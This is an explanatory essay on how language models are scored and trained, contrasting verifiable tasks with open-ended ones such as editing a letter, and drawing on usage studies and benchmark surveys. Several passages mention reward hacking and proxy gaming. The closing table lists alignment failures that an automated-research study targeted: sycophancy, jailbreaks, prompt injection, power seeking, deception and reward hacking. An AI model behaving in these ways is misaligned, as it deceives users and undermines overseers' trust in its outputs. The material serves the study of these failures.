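# Measurable alignment tasks and the open-ended uses of language models that people value

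## The argument and the ideas it rests on

Some requests to a language model have answers that another program can check. If a user asks for the sum of 4,817 and 2,956, the checking program only has to look for 7,773. If the user asks for a function that sorts dates, the checking program can run it on a few dozen lists whose correct order is known and count how many come out right (programmers call such checks unit tests). But a user might also ask the model to cut a two-page letter to an old friend down to one page without losing its warmth. A program can count the words and check that the friend's name and the date of the visit are still there, but it has no such check for warmth. Two good editors would shorten the letter differently, and there is no single correct version to compare their work against.

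The sum and the sorting function are verifiable tasks, meaning that anyone can quickly and reliably check an output against an agreed standard. The letter is an open-ended task, which has many acceptable outputs of differing quality and no single correct answer. It is also one of many requests for information transformation, in which the user supplies a text and wants it in another form that keeps the important content, as in summarising, editing, translating or restructuring. Advice and storytelling are open-ended too, but they require the model to supply more of the content. Several researchers worry that their field mostly studies verifiable tasks, because those are easy to study, while people value the models largely for other tasks. This worry combines several separate claims, and some terms are needed to state them precisely.

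### How a language model works and how researchers score it

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns probabilities to what the next token will be. Repeating this prediction produces a whole passage. Developers first train the model on trillions of tokens from web pages, books and code. After this stage, the model tends to continue a prompt, the text a user gives it, instead of answering it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) gives an example from Llama 3.1 405B Base, an untuned Meta model. Given the start of a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006, the model supplied George W. Bush's name, then continued with text about the calendar for 2009, the governor of Florida and John McCain. Tülu 3 405B, a model with further training, answered in two sentences.

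Researchers use benchmarks to compare models. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) defines a benchmark as one or more datasets together with a metric, which a research community takes to represent some task or ability and adopts as a shared way of comparing methods. The metric counts successes and failures output by output and summarizes them as a single number. Each item in the dataset typically pairs an input with the desired output, which is also called the reference, gold or ground truth (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025, *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*).

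An automatic metric is a score that a program computes without a human reading the output. For a multiple-choice question, the program checks whether the model chose the right letter. For a translation or a summary, it may compare the model's wording with a reference text that a person wrote and give a higher score for more overlap. People still choose the tasks, the data and the metric, but the test then runs without them, so a developer can repeat it throughout a model's training.

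Most such scores are proxies, which people measure or optimise in place of the outcome they want. A proxy's quality depends on its construct validity, the degree to which it measures what its makers claim it measures. Raji and colleagues distinguish this from reliability, which is whether a result repeats. A word count of the shortened letter would give the same result every time, but it would have almost no construct validity as a measure of good editing.

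When no automatic metric is adequate, researchers can ask people. A human preference rating is a person's judgement of which of two or more outputs is better, or of how good a single output is. *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* (Lambert, 2026) gives two explanations of the moon landing for a six-year-old. One describes the culmination of the Apollo program and the collection of samples, and the other describes a special rocket and two astronauts who walk around and come home safely. Most adults could tell at a glance which is better, but very few could write down a rule for a program to make that choice.

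### Training on human feedback

The same judgements can train a model as well as test it. The method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Its standard three-step form comes from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which describes how OpenAI used it to turn its GPT-3 model into InstructGPT. OpenAI later trained ChatGPT in nearly the same way.

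1. **Examples.** A team of about 40 contractors wrote demonstrations of good replies, and the developers trained GPT-3 to imitate them. This dataset held about 13,000 prompts.
2. **Reward model.** For each of about 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine outputs. The developers used the rankings to train a reward model, a model that predicts which output people would prefer.
3. **Reinforcement learning.** The language model wrote replies to about 31,000 further prompts, the reward model scored each reply, and a training algorithm made high-scoring kinds of reply more likely.

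The second step does most of the conceptual work. A ranking of nine outputs contains 36 pairs, since each output meets every other one once, and each pair records a human choice. The reward model reads a prompt and an output and returns one number, r. Training adjusts the model until its numbers predict the choices under this rule:

probability that a person prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

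If two letters get equal scores, the model predicts that people will choose each one half the time. If one letter scores 1 point higher, the model predicts that people will choose it about 73% of the time, and if it scores 2 points higher, about 88%. Only the difference between scores matters, so adding ten points to every score would not change the predictions. A score of 3 therefore means that the people who did the ranking would probably prefer that letter to one with a score of 2, not that the letter is good.

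In the third step, the algorithm maximises the reward minus a penalty that grows as the model drifts from the version produced in step one. Ouyang and colleagues added the penalty because the reward model is only a proxy, and a language model trained hard enough to maximise a proxy can produce outputs that score well but that no reader would want. The procedure worked well by its own standard, since the contractors preferred the outputs of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

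For verifiable tasks, developers can leave out the reward model. They check the final answer to a mathematics problem, or run tests on code, and give the reward directly. Lambert describes this reward as exact, in contrast to the learned one. It is exact only with respect to the check, since a function that sorts dates can pass every unit test and still fail on a leap year the tests didn't include. Even so, a developer who has an automatic score for a task can use it to train a model.

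### Which sense of alignment

In this argument, a model is aligned if it acts as its user and its developer intend. Ouyang and colleagues use the word in roughly this way, and they count as intentions both explicit instructions and things that users take for granted, such as that the model will not make up facts or insult anyone. They acknowledge that they inferred these intentions indirectly, because their contractors had not written most of the prompts and had to guess what the people who wrote them wanted. The resulting model fits the preferences of a particular group, mostly the contractors and the researchers, and Ouyang and colleagues do not claim that it fits human values in general.

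Alignment has other senses. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) separates an agent that does what a person instructs from one that does what the person intends. A model that followed instructions literally could shorten the letter by deleting page two. The same paper warns that clearly expressed intentions may themselves be faulty. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) adds preferences, interests and values to the list of possible targets. It cautions against relying on the preferences that people's choices seem to reveal, because these can be misinformed or harmful. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that preferences can serve as proxies for a person's values but should not be a model's ultimate target. If that is right, even a perfect record of what raters prefer would not fully capture what a model should aim at.

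A measurable alignment task tests whether a model behaves as intended, and researchers can score it easily and consistently. Examples include toxicity tests, which score outputs for abusive language, and truthfulness tests built on common misconceptions. But if alignment means acting as the user intends, then a correct, inoffensive but cold version of the letter is also a small failure of alignment, and neither kind of test would catch it. So the argument applies to alignment research as much as to research on what models can do.

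### The argument, premise by premise

Ouyang and colleagues gave an early version of the argument in their InstructGPT paper. Shen and Guestrin (2025), in *Societal Impacts Research Requires Benchmarks for Creative Composition Tasks*, make much of the same case for everyday writing that calls for some creativity. In full it has four premises:

1. Much of the value of language models lies in open-ended tasks.
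2. Open-ended tasks resist automatic scoring.
3. Researchers favour tasks that they can score.
4. Developers' effort follows the score.

Conclusion: progress as benchmarks measure it can part from progress in what people value.

Premise 1 is empirical once someone defines "value". Counting prompts is an easy measure, but it may not be the right one, since a person may send fifty prompts for a story that fills an evening and only one to find the fault in a payroll program. Measuring time saved or money paid could give quite different answers. The premise would fail if, on some defensible measure, nearly all the value came from verifiable tasks such as coding and calculation. A bare majority for those tasks would not refute it, because the premise is worded as "much", not "most".

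Premise 2 is partly conceptual. Shen and Guestrin identify three assumptions behind the usual metrics for generated text: that there is a reference answer to compare with, that a scorer can judge each response on its own, and that quality is objective. Creative requests break all three. A story that resembled the reference would not be novel, nobody can judge novelty without looking at other stories, and readers can disagree about a story without any of them being mistaken. The case is weaker for information transformation. Shen and Guestrin say that requests to edit or reformat a text do not call for novelty, so for the letter only the worries about references and objectivity remain. Those worries are real, because the quality of such outputs can have many aspects and can depend on context (*Rethinking Model Evaluation as Narrowing the Socio-Technical Gap*, 2023).

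An open-ended task has no answer key, more or less by definition, but a program could still score one, and its scores might agree with careful readers' judgments about as often as the readers agree with each other. The obvious candidate is a model judge, a language model that developers prompt to grade model outputs. Whether any program meets that standard is an empirical question. Premise 2 would be false in the sense that matters if one met it for letters, summaries and stories, and if its scores stayed trustworthy after developers began to train against them.

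Premise 3 is an empirical claim about what researchers do and why. Evidence that published benchmarks cover the same mix of tasks as everyday use would refute it. Evidence that benchmarks overrepresent mathematics and code would support only the claim about what researchers do, because they might choose those tasks for their importance rather than because they are easy to score.

Premise 4 is a causal claim. Barres, Barton and colleagues (2026) write in *Harder Than the Task* that researchers use benchmarks to compare systems, but that benchmarks can also set direction, because laboratories can prioritize any score that exists and work to raise it. *LitBench* (2025) makes the converse claim about creative writing, that the lack of ground-truth labels makes outputs hard to verify and so holds back progress. The premise would be false if developers decided what to improve mainly from users'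 complaints and their own reading of outputs, and used benchmark scores for publicity. Outsiders would have trouble checking this because, as Lambert points out, the leading laboratories have many evaluations that the public cannot see.

Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion also depends on the assumption that skill on scored tasks does not fully carry over to other tasks. If training on mathematics and code also made models better at writing letters, developers could focus on scores and users would still get what they wanted. Suppose, hypothetically, that 40% of a model's requests are verifiable and 60% are open-ended, that all requests matter equally, and that a new version handles 30 percentage points more of the verifiable ones well. The benchmark shows a gain of 30 points. Users see the same overall gain if open-ended performance also rises by 30 points, a gain of 12 points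 if it stays flat, and no overall gain if it falls by 20 points.

Measured progress can also diverge from the progress people value even when open-ended tasks are not neglected. Under Goodhart's law, a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) applies this to benchmarks. A model may score higher because it is familiar with the test, in which case its score overstates its ability even on the kind of task the benchmark covers.

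The conclusion is only that the two kinds of progress *can* diverge. Showing that they have requires measuring progress on open-ended tasks, and premise 2 implies that there is no easy way to do this. Human preference ratings are the usual substitute, but they are also proxies. A defender of the argument must therefore hold that patient human readers can judge open-ended quality even though automatic metrics can't.

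## What people use language models for, and what benchmarks cover

The argument's first premise is that much of the value of language models lies in open-ended tasks. Whether this is true depends on which of at least four meanings of "valuable" is used. A use can be frequent, which a company can measure by counting requests in its logs. People can pay for it, which shows up in revenue. It can be consequential, meaning that a good or bad output changes what happens to somebody, which a researcher could only learn by tracking what happens after the output is used. Or users can cherish it, meaning that they would be sorry to lose it regardless of its price or consequences.

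How often people make a request, whether they pay for it, how much is at stake, and how much they value the result can easily differ. Someone may ask for help with a letter to an old friend only once a year, on a free account and with little at stake, yet remember that request above others. A script that reformats a firm's invoices every night is frequent and paid for, but probably nobody values it much personally. Most of the published evidence concerns frequency, because companies hold the logs and can easily sort them with a language model.

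### Counting prompts in 2022

In an early count for the InstructGPT project, Ouyang and colleagues had contractors sort customers' prompts into ten categories. The largest was generation, at 45.6%, which covers requests such as a short story about a bear who goes to the beach. Brainstorming added 11.2%, bringing the two to about 57%. Classification and question answering, which public datasets favoured, made up about 18%. Like generation and brainstorming, chat (8.4%), rewriting (6.6%) and summarisation (4.2%) mostly lack an answer key, and including them raises the open-ended share to 76%.

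The sample is skewed because the researchers took prompts that customers typed into the Playground, a web page for trying out the models by hand, and left out requests from customers' finished products. They also removed near-duplicates and kept no more than 200 prompts per user, so a company that used GPT-3 to classify ten thousand support tickets a day would hardly show up. The 57% is a better guide to the variety of things people wanted to try than to the volume of work the models were doing.

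Ouyang and colleagues also tested whether training on public datasets prepares a model for such prompts. FLAN and T0 are two large collections of those datasets, with a plain-language instruction attached to each task. The researchers trained copies of the largest GPT-3 on about a million examples from each collection, then asked contractors to compare these models' outputs with InstructGPT's on customers' prompts. The contractors preferred InstructGPT's output to the FLAN model's 78% of the time and to the T0 model's 79%.

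These margins probably overstate the effect of the data, because InstructGPT was also trained on contractors' preferences. The model from the first training step is a better comparison, since it had learned from only about 13,000 demonstrations and no rankings. Contractors preferred the FLAN model's output to this model's only about 30% of the time, and the T0 model's about 27%. The demonstration dataset gave better results than the FLAN and T0 datasets at roughly one seventy-fifth the size, though the test prompts came from the same source as its own.

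Ouyang and colleagues offer two explanations. Public datasets capture tasks that are easy to score automatically, such as classification, question answering and, to some extent, summarisation and translation, whereas most customers wanted something else. People who build public datasets also struggle to collect inputs as varied as those real users send. Only the first explanation concerns scoring. A public dataset of letters and stories, which are hard to score automatically, could have just as little variety if a handful of researchers had thought up all the requests. They ran no experiment to separate the two explanations, so their result is good evidence that public datasets fitted users' requests poorly, but it doesn't show how much of the misfit came from a preference for scorable tasks.

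Training on human preferences also made the model worse at first on several public tests, including two of reading comprehension and one of French-to-English translation. The researchers recovered most of the loss by mixing some of GPT-3's original training text back in. So, at least for this generation of models, a gain on one kind of task didn't guarantee a gain on the other.

### What people ask for now

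The Playground's customers were a small and technical group. By July 2025, about 700 million people used ChatGPT every week, and in *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) studied what they asked for. The researchers, most of them at OpenAI, sampled one message from each of about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to June 2025. A language model sorted the messages by topic, and nobody on the team read them. To check the sorting, the team compared the model's labels with human labels on a public set of conversations.

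Writing fell from 36% of messages in July 2024 to 24% a year later, but the number of writing requests nearly quadrupled because daily traffic grew from 451 million messages in June 2024 to 2.6 billion in June 2025. Writing was the largest topic among work-related messages, at about 40%.

About two-thirds of the writing requests asked ChatGPT to edit, criticise, translate or summarise text that the user had supplied. Writing made up about 28% of all messages in the sample, so these requests were nearly a fifth of the total. The two-thirds may be a little high, because it includes a category for "argument or summary generation", and someone who wants an argument may supply no text. Without that category, the proportion would still be a little over half. Information transformation is therefore a main use of the most popular chatbot, and the letter is a more typical request than it might seem.

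Fiction accounted for only 1.4% of messages and computer programming for 4.2%, though both feature heavily in debates about language models.

The other large topics were practical guidance, which stayed at about 29%, and seeking information, which rose from 14% to 24%. Chatterji and colleagues illustrate the difference with a runner who might ask for the Boston Marathon's qualifying times, which are the same for everybody, or for a training plan, which depends on the runner. This distinction is close to the one between verifiable and open-ended tasks. Roughly divided this way, the open-ended topics (writing and practical guidance) made up about 53% of messages in mid-2025, and the topics that usually have an outside standard (seeking information and technical help) made up about 29%. Some messages don't fit the division, since recipes count as information and a pupil's algebra question counts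 as guidance, but many would have to be misclassified for the open-ended share to be small.

The study covers only consumer accounts, so it leaves out businesses, universities and programmers who use OpenAI's models through other software. Technical help fell from 12% to about 5% of messages during the year, and Chatterji and colleagues suggest that programming may have moved to those channels. The 4.2% figure therefore understates how much code OpenAI's models write.

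Anthropic's Claude attracts more programmers. Chatterji and colleagues cite an earlier finding that 33% of work-related Claude conversations concerned coding, and attribute the gap partly to differences between the users. In India, Claude's second-largest market, 45.2% of tasks belong to software occupations, according to The Indian Express' *India is the No. 2 market for Claude* (2026).

The June 2026 edition of the Economic Index, Anthropic's recurring study of how people use Claude, was the first to sort conversations by their main output. Explanations were the most common, at 17%, followed by documents and reports at 15% and guidance at 11%. Conversational outputs such as explanations and advice made up about a third, written deliverables another third, and code and other technical work about a sixth. Anthropic had published no newer general edition by mid-November.

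The breakdown covers Claude's chat product and Cowork, its agent for office work. It omits Claude Code, where programmers do much of their work, so a sixth is a low estimate of coding's share across all of Anthropic's products. Coding could well rank first in a count of sessions across all of them.

Even that would not settle how much of the use is verifiable, because some of what the logs count as code is partly open-ended. Anthropic also had a classifier rate how much Claude decided for itself in each conversation, on a scale from 1 to 5. Calculations, translations and simple questions rated lowest, while apps, websites, games and presentations rated highest because they involve choosing among many possibilities. For example, a program can check that a website's buttons work, but two good designers would lay the site out differently.

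### Spending, consequences and attachment

Evidence on spending suggests a larger role for code than message counts do. Rijo (2026), in *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*, reports from the prospectus for Anthropic's stock market listing that business users who don't write code spend on average less than $75 a month. This fits the common view that programmers bring in a disproportionate share of revenue, although the figure is an average per person, and many light users could still add up to a large share.

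Spending also depends on how much computing a task needs. In Anthropic's data, a conversation about building an app uses more than three times as many tokens as the median conversation, while a typical explanation uses about a fifth of the median, so the app takes at least fifteen times as many tokens as the explanation. A customer who pays by the token will spend more on the app even if the explanation matters just as much.

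Anthropic draws a more favourable conclusion from token counts, that more valuable work tends to use more computing. It matched each work-related conversation to the occupation that usually does such a task, then compared token use with that occupation's median wage. Marketing managers earn about twice as much as editors ($80 an hour against $37), and conversations about their tasks use about 2.5 times as many tokens. There are large exceptions. Pharmacists earn nearly three times as much as statistical assistants, but conversations about pharmacists' tasks use about a twentieth as many tokens.

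Wages are a rough proxy for value here because they measure what people in an occupation earn, while one answer may be valuable to a pharmacist because it prevents a mistake. The comparison also leaves out personal uses, such as the letter to a friend. The link between wages and tokens doesn't particularly favour verifiable work either, since much of what a marketing manager produces can't be checked against an answer key.

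People can also value a service at more than they pay for it. Chatterji and colleagues cite an estimate by Collis and Brynjolfsson that Americans gained at least $97 billion from generative AI in 2024 beyond what they paid for it. The estimate comes from experiments in which people chose between keeping generative AI and giving it up. It is a better measure of what users care about than revenue is, particularly for a product that many people use without paying. However, it covers generative AI as a whole and can't be broken down by use.

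There is less evidence on consequences. Anthropic's study of scientists, published in November 2026, gives one example of a frequent use that was not ranked the most important. Data analysis made up 33.7% of the Claude sessions, but the scientists Anthropic surveyed ranked coming up with ideas and gathering data as more important to research results, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis*. Of those two activities, coming up with ideas is plainly open-ended.

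Shen and Guestrin argue that everyday writing matters because of its consequences. A cover letter affects how an employer compares an applicant with others, and a model that gives different advice to people from different cultures may narrow some people's options. They also point to invented facts in business plans and academic work. These harms are plausible, and Shen and Guestrin cite studies that found bias in constructed examples, such as recommendation letters, but they don't measure how often such outputs change a real outcome. Code has consequences too, since an error in payroll software can leave people unpaid. The possible consequences are a good reason to consider open-ended tasks important, but they don't show that these tasks matter more than others.

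There is only indirect evidence of which uses people value most. By Anthropic's count, more than 80% of the conversations in which Claude produced creative writing were personal, and most of those involved fan fiction, invented worlds or poetry. Only 13% were for work, mainly scripts for short videos, screenplays and speeches. People who write fan fiction without pay presumably enjoy it, but the classifier recorded the purpose of each conversation, not how much the person cared about it. Fiction makes up only 1.4% of ChatGPT messages, which is a fair reason to doubt that storytelling is a typical use. It is weaker evidence that storytelling doesn't matter, because 1.4% of 2.6 billion daily messages is still about 37 million a day.

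Chatterji and colleagues divided ChatGPT messages into asking, where the user wants information or advice (49%), doing, where the user wants the model to produce something (40%), and expressing, where the user wants neither (11%). Users rated asking messages higher than the others, as did a classifier that estimates satisfaction. This may mean that people value advice more than drafts, that ChatGPT was better at giving advice, or that people judge drafts more strictly because they will use them under their own name.

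Usage figures are also an imperfect guide to what developers should work on next, because the current mix of requests is partly a result of past development. People ask for what the models already do well, so if developers have neglected some kind of task, few people will request it and it will look unimportant in the logs. Chatterji and colleagues attribute the growth in use within each group of users partly to better models and partly to people slowly discovering what they could ask for.

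Premise 1 holds comfortably for chat products when uses are weighted by frequency. The case for it is weaker when they are weighted by spending, and it may fail for coding products, depending on how much of the coding is really verifiable. It probably holds when uses are weighted by their consequences or by people's attachment to them, but nobody has measured this well.

### What the benchmarks leave out

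Shen and Guestrin looked task by task for open-ended uses that benchmarks don't cover. They started with two million prompts from two public collections, WildChat and LMSYS-Chat, whose users had agreed to let the sites record their conversations. They removed toxic, non-English, very short and duplicate prompts, sorted the rest into 50 topics per collection, and kept the topics in which at least 30% of the prompts contained creative words. This left 43 topics and 289,000 prompts, about 14% of the original number. They then identified by hand the kinds of request in a subsample from each topic.

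The two million is therefore the size of the pool they drew from, and people examined only a small part of it. The method suits its main purpose of discovering kinds of request that broad labels such as "creative writing" conceal. The resulting list includes fan fiction, condolence messages and performance reviews, but it can't show how common each kind is. To estimate how common such requests are, Shen and Guestrin used the categories in four earlier datasets. Creative composition, their term for tasks that call for something new within given constraints, made up 28% to 62% of use in those datasets. One of the four is the InstructGPT dataset, so the range doesn't independently support the 57% figure. The two collections Shen and Guestrin read also come from sites where people went to try out or compare chatbots, in 2023 and 2024.

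Shen and Guestrin then compared the requests with existing tests. Fiction had plenty of tests, many aimed at the level of a professional author. They report that there were none for titles and names, business ideas, academic writing or job application materials. This is slightly overstated, since their own chart lists some tests of titles and one résumé test whose data is not public. They also looked at two broad test suites, BIG-bench and HELM. The shortened versions used for the public leaderboards include tasks with a single correct answer and leave out the creative ones.

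This coverage is a poor match for the ChatGPT figures. Researchers had built at least eight tests or datasets for stories and scripts, which few people request, and very few for the emails, applications and reports that people often request. A lack of answer keys can't explain the difference, since neither short stories nor cover letters have them. Because creative composition requires something new, the analysis also mostly omits editing and translation, which make up most of the writing on ChatGPT.

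Miller and Tang (2025), in *Evaluating LLM Metrics Through Real-World Capabilities*, cover more of that ground. They began with a survey of Danish workers that had identified job tasks ChatGPT could do in half the usual time. They grouped these tasks, which they count as 21 in one place and 32 in another, into six capabilities. They then took the 100 most common job tasks in Anthropic's data on more than four million Claude prompts and assigned each to one or more of the six capabilities. Those 100 tasks accounted for just over half of all use. Finally, they listed about twenty benchmarks that seven leading developers cite when they release models, searched for others, and chose the best fit for each capability.

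| Capability | Share of use in the top 100 tasks | Type of evaluation needed | Benchmark chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical assistance | 65.1% | Objective | WebDev Arena |
| Reviewing work | 58.9% | Both | None |
| Generation | 25.5% | Subjective | Chatbot Arena, creative writing |
| Information retrieval | 16.6% | Objective | SimpleQA |
| Summarisation | 16.6% | Subjective | MRCR |
| Data structuring | 4.0% | Objective | None |

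The shares add up to 187% because most tasks involve more than one capability. Reviewing work appears in 58.9% of heavy use and has no dedicated benchmark, but the category is very broad. Miller and Tang's example is modifying existing software to correct errors, and SWE-bench, one of the benchmarks they list, tests whether models can fix faults in real software projects. Part of the 58.9% is therefore debugging, which researchers test a great deal. Proofreading, adjusting tone and commenting on structure do lack benchmarks, but the figure doesn't show how common those uses are.

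The shares have other limitations. Miller and Tang made the assignments themselves and wrote an example prompt for each, so they judged job descriptions rather than users' actual words. The job categories exclude personal use, and the data counts prompts rather than people. Miller and Tang cite a survey in which 88% of the employees who used AI at work had non-technical jobs, while nearly two-thirds of the heavily used prompts concerned technical assistance. They suggest that developers send many prompts in a row and other workers send fewer, though they say this needs its own study. If they are right, counting people would make code look less important and office writing more important.

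Miller and Tang's choice of MRCR for summarisation raises a different problem. MRCR is a retrieval test in which the model has to find the right item among closely related pieces of information planted in a long artificial text. Summarising also requires attention to a long document, but a summariser has to decide what matters, whereas in MRCR the question specifies what to find. A model could find every planted item and still cut the best paragraph when shortening the letter. Miller and Tang themselves describe summarising as extracting key information and presenting it concisely, and they say its evaluation is subjective. They preferred MRCR partly because it gives a more objective signal, although they criticise the field for the same preference for easy scoring.

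Miller and Tang's chart comparing models uses another benchmark, FACTS Grounding, on which Google's Gemini 2.5 scored 89.1% and Claude 79.4%. It tests whether the source document supports what the model wrote. This is closer to summarising, since a summary should not include invented claims, but a summary can be accurate in every sentence and still leave out the main point. With either benchmark, the table overstates how well summarisation is covered, and probably at most three capabilities had adequate coverage in May 2025, when Miller and Tang collected the scores.

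The tasks with benchmarks in the table aren't simply the ones a program can score. Technical assistance counts as objective, but Miller and Tang thought the most realistic test of it was WebDev Arena, where people vote on which of two websites is better. Data structuring also counts as objective, but it has no benchmark. Miller and Tang's example is converting a list of references from Chicago to APA style, which follows published rules that a program could check, so difficulty of scoring can't be why nobody had built a widely used test for it. The reason may be its small share of use, or the task may simply have seemed too dull.

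## What makes a task measurable, and which alignment tasks are

How measurable a task is depends on how easily and repeatably people can score its outputs, and on how closely the scores match the outputs' quality. In a few days, a programmer could write a decent scorer for converting references from Chicago to APA style, but not for the warmth of a letter. Most tasks fall between these two, because a program can check some of what matters in an output but not all of it.

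### Wei's five conditions

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei lists five conditions that make a task easy to verify. The letter to an old friend meets some of them better than others.

Wei's objective truth condition is that everyone agrees on what a good solution is. An arithmetic problem meets this condition, but the letter only partly does. Two editors may disagree about whether to keep an anecdote, though both would reject a version that left out the reason for writing.

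Checking should also be fast (a few seconds per solution) and scalable (many solutions can be checked at once). Computers can run thousands of unit tests in parallel. Readers are slower, and the thousandth reading takes as long as the first. If one person had to read eight attempts at each of 30,000 requests during training, at five minutes an attempt, the reading would take 20,000 hours, or about ten years of full-time work.

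Wei calls a check low-noise when its result correlates as tightly as possible with the quality of the solution. A check can fall short because it is unreliable, as when a tired reader's scores vary from day to day. It can also lack construct validity, like a word count, which never varies but hardly correlates with good editing.

The remaining condition is a continuous reward, meaning that it is easy to rank many solutions to the same problem. The letter meets this condition fairly well, because a reader can usually rank three versions of it. Most benchmarks meet it poorly, because they mark each answer only as right or wrong. Wei argues that averaging over many examples still produces a continuous score. That is enough to compare two models, but it helps less in training on a single hard problem. If every attempt fails, the average is zero and the developer can't tell which attempt came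 closest.

Wei concludes from these conditions that the ease of training AI to do a task is "proportional" to how verifiable the task is, which he calls verifier's law. He adds that AI will solve every task that is solvable and easy to verify. He reasons that a neural network learns most when developers can make many small adjustments to it, each based on good information about which outputs were better. His main example is AlphaEvolve, a Google system that repeatedly proposes, scores and improves solutions. It worked on finding the smallest hexagon that can hold eleven hexagons of a given size. This problem meets all five conditions, and Wei expects AI to solve every solvable problem of that kind within a few years.

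"Proportional" can't be meant literally, since nobody has a unit for verifiability. As evidence for the law, Wei points out that most benchmarks are easy to verify and that AI has solved most of them, but he also says that benchmarks that fail the first four conditions would struggle to become popular. If so, there are few popular benchmarks for hard-to-verify tasks, and we can't tell whether AI progressed more slowly on those tasks or researchers just didn't measure the progress. A better test would compare progress on two parts of the same skill, one easy to verify and one not. Two benchmarks from 2026, covered at the end of this discussion of measurability, come close to this.

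### Verifiable, easy, objective and agreed

A verifiable task may be very hard to do. A sudoku can take an hour to solve and a minute to check. Wei calls this gap the asymmetry of verification, and it varies a lot between tasks. Adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work to check as to do, and fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it. But measurability depends more on how much work the check takes than on the size of the gap. A computer can check the sum of two 900-digit numbers instantly, so the task is fully measurable even though it has no asymmetry.

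Wei also says that anyone can quickly verify whether a website like Instagram works, although engineers need years to build one. This is true of the parts a visitor sees, but posting a photograph and watching it appear doesn't show whether the site stores passwords safely.

Some questions have an objective answer that nobody can get quickly. Wei's example is whether a new diet of only bison and broccoli would benefit the general population, which would take years to find out. Other tasks are verifiable even though the right answer depends on a convention. The committee that wrote the rules of APA style could have chosen different ones, but because the rules are written down, a program can check a list of references against them.

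Wei's objective-truth condition is really about agreement, which is different again. People can agree and be wrong. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, note that nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted that light travels through a medium called the aether, so an answer key from 1880 would have marked the correct answer wrong. People can also agree without being able to state the rule they follow, as when they recognise a bus in a photograph.

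### Five hard cases

A program can check every step of a proof written in a formal language such as Lean, which makes writing one about as verifiable as any task gets. The program can't check whether the formal statement matches what the mathematician meant to prove, whether the proof is illuminating, or whether the theorem is worth having. A proof in ordinary prose needs an expert reader, and Bowkis and colleagues mention that models have produced false proofs that look compelling.

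A program can check that a translation of the letter keeps every name, date, amount and paragraph. It can also check some aspects of tone. In a German version, the writer should address an old friend with the informal "du", and a program could flag every formal "Sie". But a letter can use "du" throughout and still read like a notice from a bank. Judging that takes someone who reads both languages well, and two such people may prefer different versions.

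When a model cuts a 1,000-word text to 800 words, a program can check the length exactly, but length is nearly worthless as a measure of quality, because deleting every fifth word would also leave exactly 800. A grammar checker would flag the result of such deletions, and a comparison with the original would detect invented sentences. None of these checks measures how well the model chose which 200 words the reader can do without.

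**A story that must contain three given words** can again be checked perfectly, but the check covers very little. If a word is missing, the story has failed, but a story with all three may be anything from a masterpiece to a single dull sentence.

**Advice whose result shows in a year.** Suppose someone asks whether to leave a steady job. A program or an expert can immediately check parts of the answer, such as the notice period or the tax rules. The outcome comes too late to be of much use in training, and it is noisy because it depends on many things besides the advice. If 60% of people who follow ordinary advice are content a year later, compared with 65% of those who follow better advice, a researcher would have to track about 1,500 people in each group to detect the difference reliably. Being content is also only a proxy for having chosen well.

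In most of these cases, the program is good at finding definite faults but poor at ranking outputs that have none. Developers can still use such checks as filters, but it is misleading to report the share of outputs that passed as a measure of quality.

### Alignment tests and what they cover

The best-known measurable alignment tasks also test for definite faults. They include toxicity tests, truthfulness tests, and constraint tests, which check whether the model obeyed an explicit instruction such as a limit of two paragraphs.

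Ouyang and colleagues' 2022 InstructGPT study used both a program and people to rate the same outputs for toxicity. Three models continued 1,729 sentence openings from a dataset called RealToxicityPrompts, once with an instruction to be respectful and once without. Perspective, an online service that estimates how toxic a passage is, scored the continuations, and contractors rated them as well. The cheaper automated score was good enough for this comparison, because both methods gave the same main result: InstructGPT wrote less toxic text than GPT-3 with the instruction, and the two were about the same without it.

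The contractors also rated how well each continuation followed from its opening and which outputs they preferred overall. The model trained only on demonstrations was the least toxic, but its continuations fitted their openings worst and the contractors liked them least. Ouyang and colleagues suggest that it may have produced very short or broken replies. A model can get an excellent toxicity score by writing almost nothing, and only the additional human ratings showed that this model might have done something similar.

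The score also depends on what the model was asked to do. When the researchers explicitly requested toxic text, InstructGPT's output was much more toxic than GPT-3's. That is better alignment if the standard is following instructions, but worse if it is avoiding harm. Perspective's score is the same under either standard, so people have to decide which one they mean.

Truthfulness tests have a similar loophole, since a model that declines every question never says anything false. TruthfulQA, the test that Ouyang and colleagues used, closes this loophole for its own questions by scoring whether answers are informative as well as true. InstructGPT gave answers that were both true and informative about twice as often as GPT-3 did. The test doesn't measure how often the model would invent a detail in a user's business plan.

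Explicit constraints are the easiest of the three to score if they are exact, because a program can count paragraphs or look for a required word. "Keep it friendly" is just as explicit, but a program can't check it by counting.

### Training against the tests

If verifier's law holds for alignment, the failures that researchers can measure should be the easiest to train away. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) chose ten failures that already had benchmarks and set AI agents to reduce them.

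| Failure | What counts as failing |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Giving in to a user's false belief |
| Jailbreaks | Obeying a harmful request disguised to get past safeguards |
| Prompt injection | Obeying an instruction hidden in the material being processed |
| Power seeking | Taking covert or harmful actions for needless advantage |
| Deception | Stating, under pressure, what the model has internally marked as false |
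| Hallucination | Making claims that the supplied source doesn't support |
| Social bias | Letting a person's demographic group drive the content |
| Privacy violation | Revealing or using personal information improperly |
| Reward hacking | Exploiting a proxy instead of doing what the user wants |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answering confidently without the knowledge to do so |

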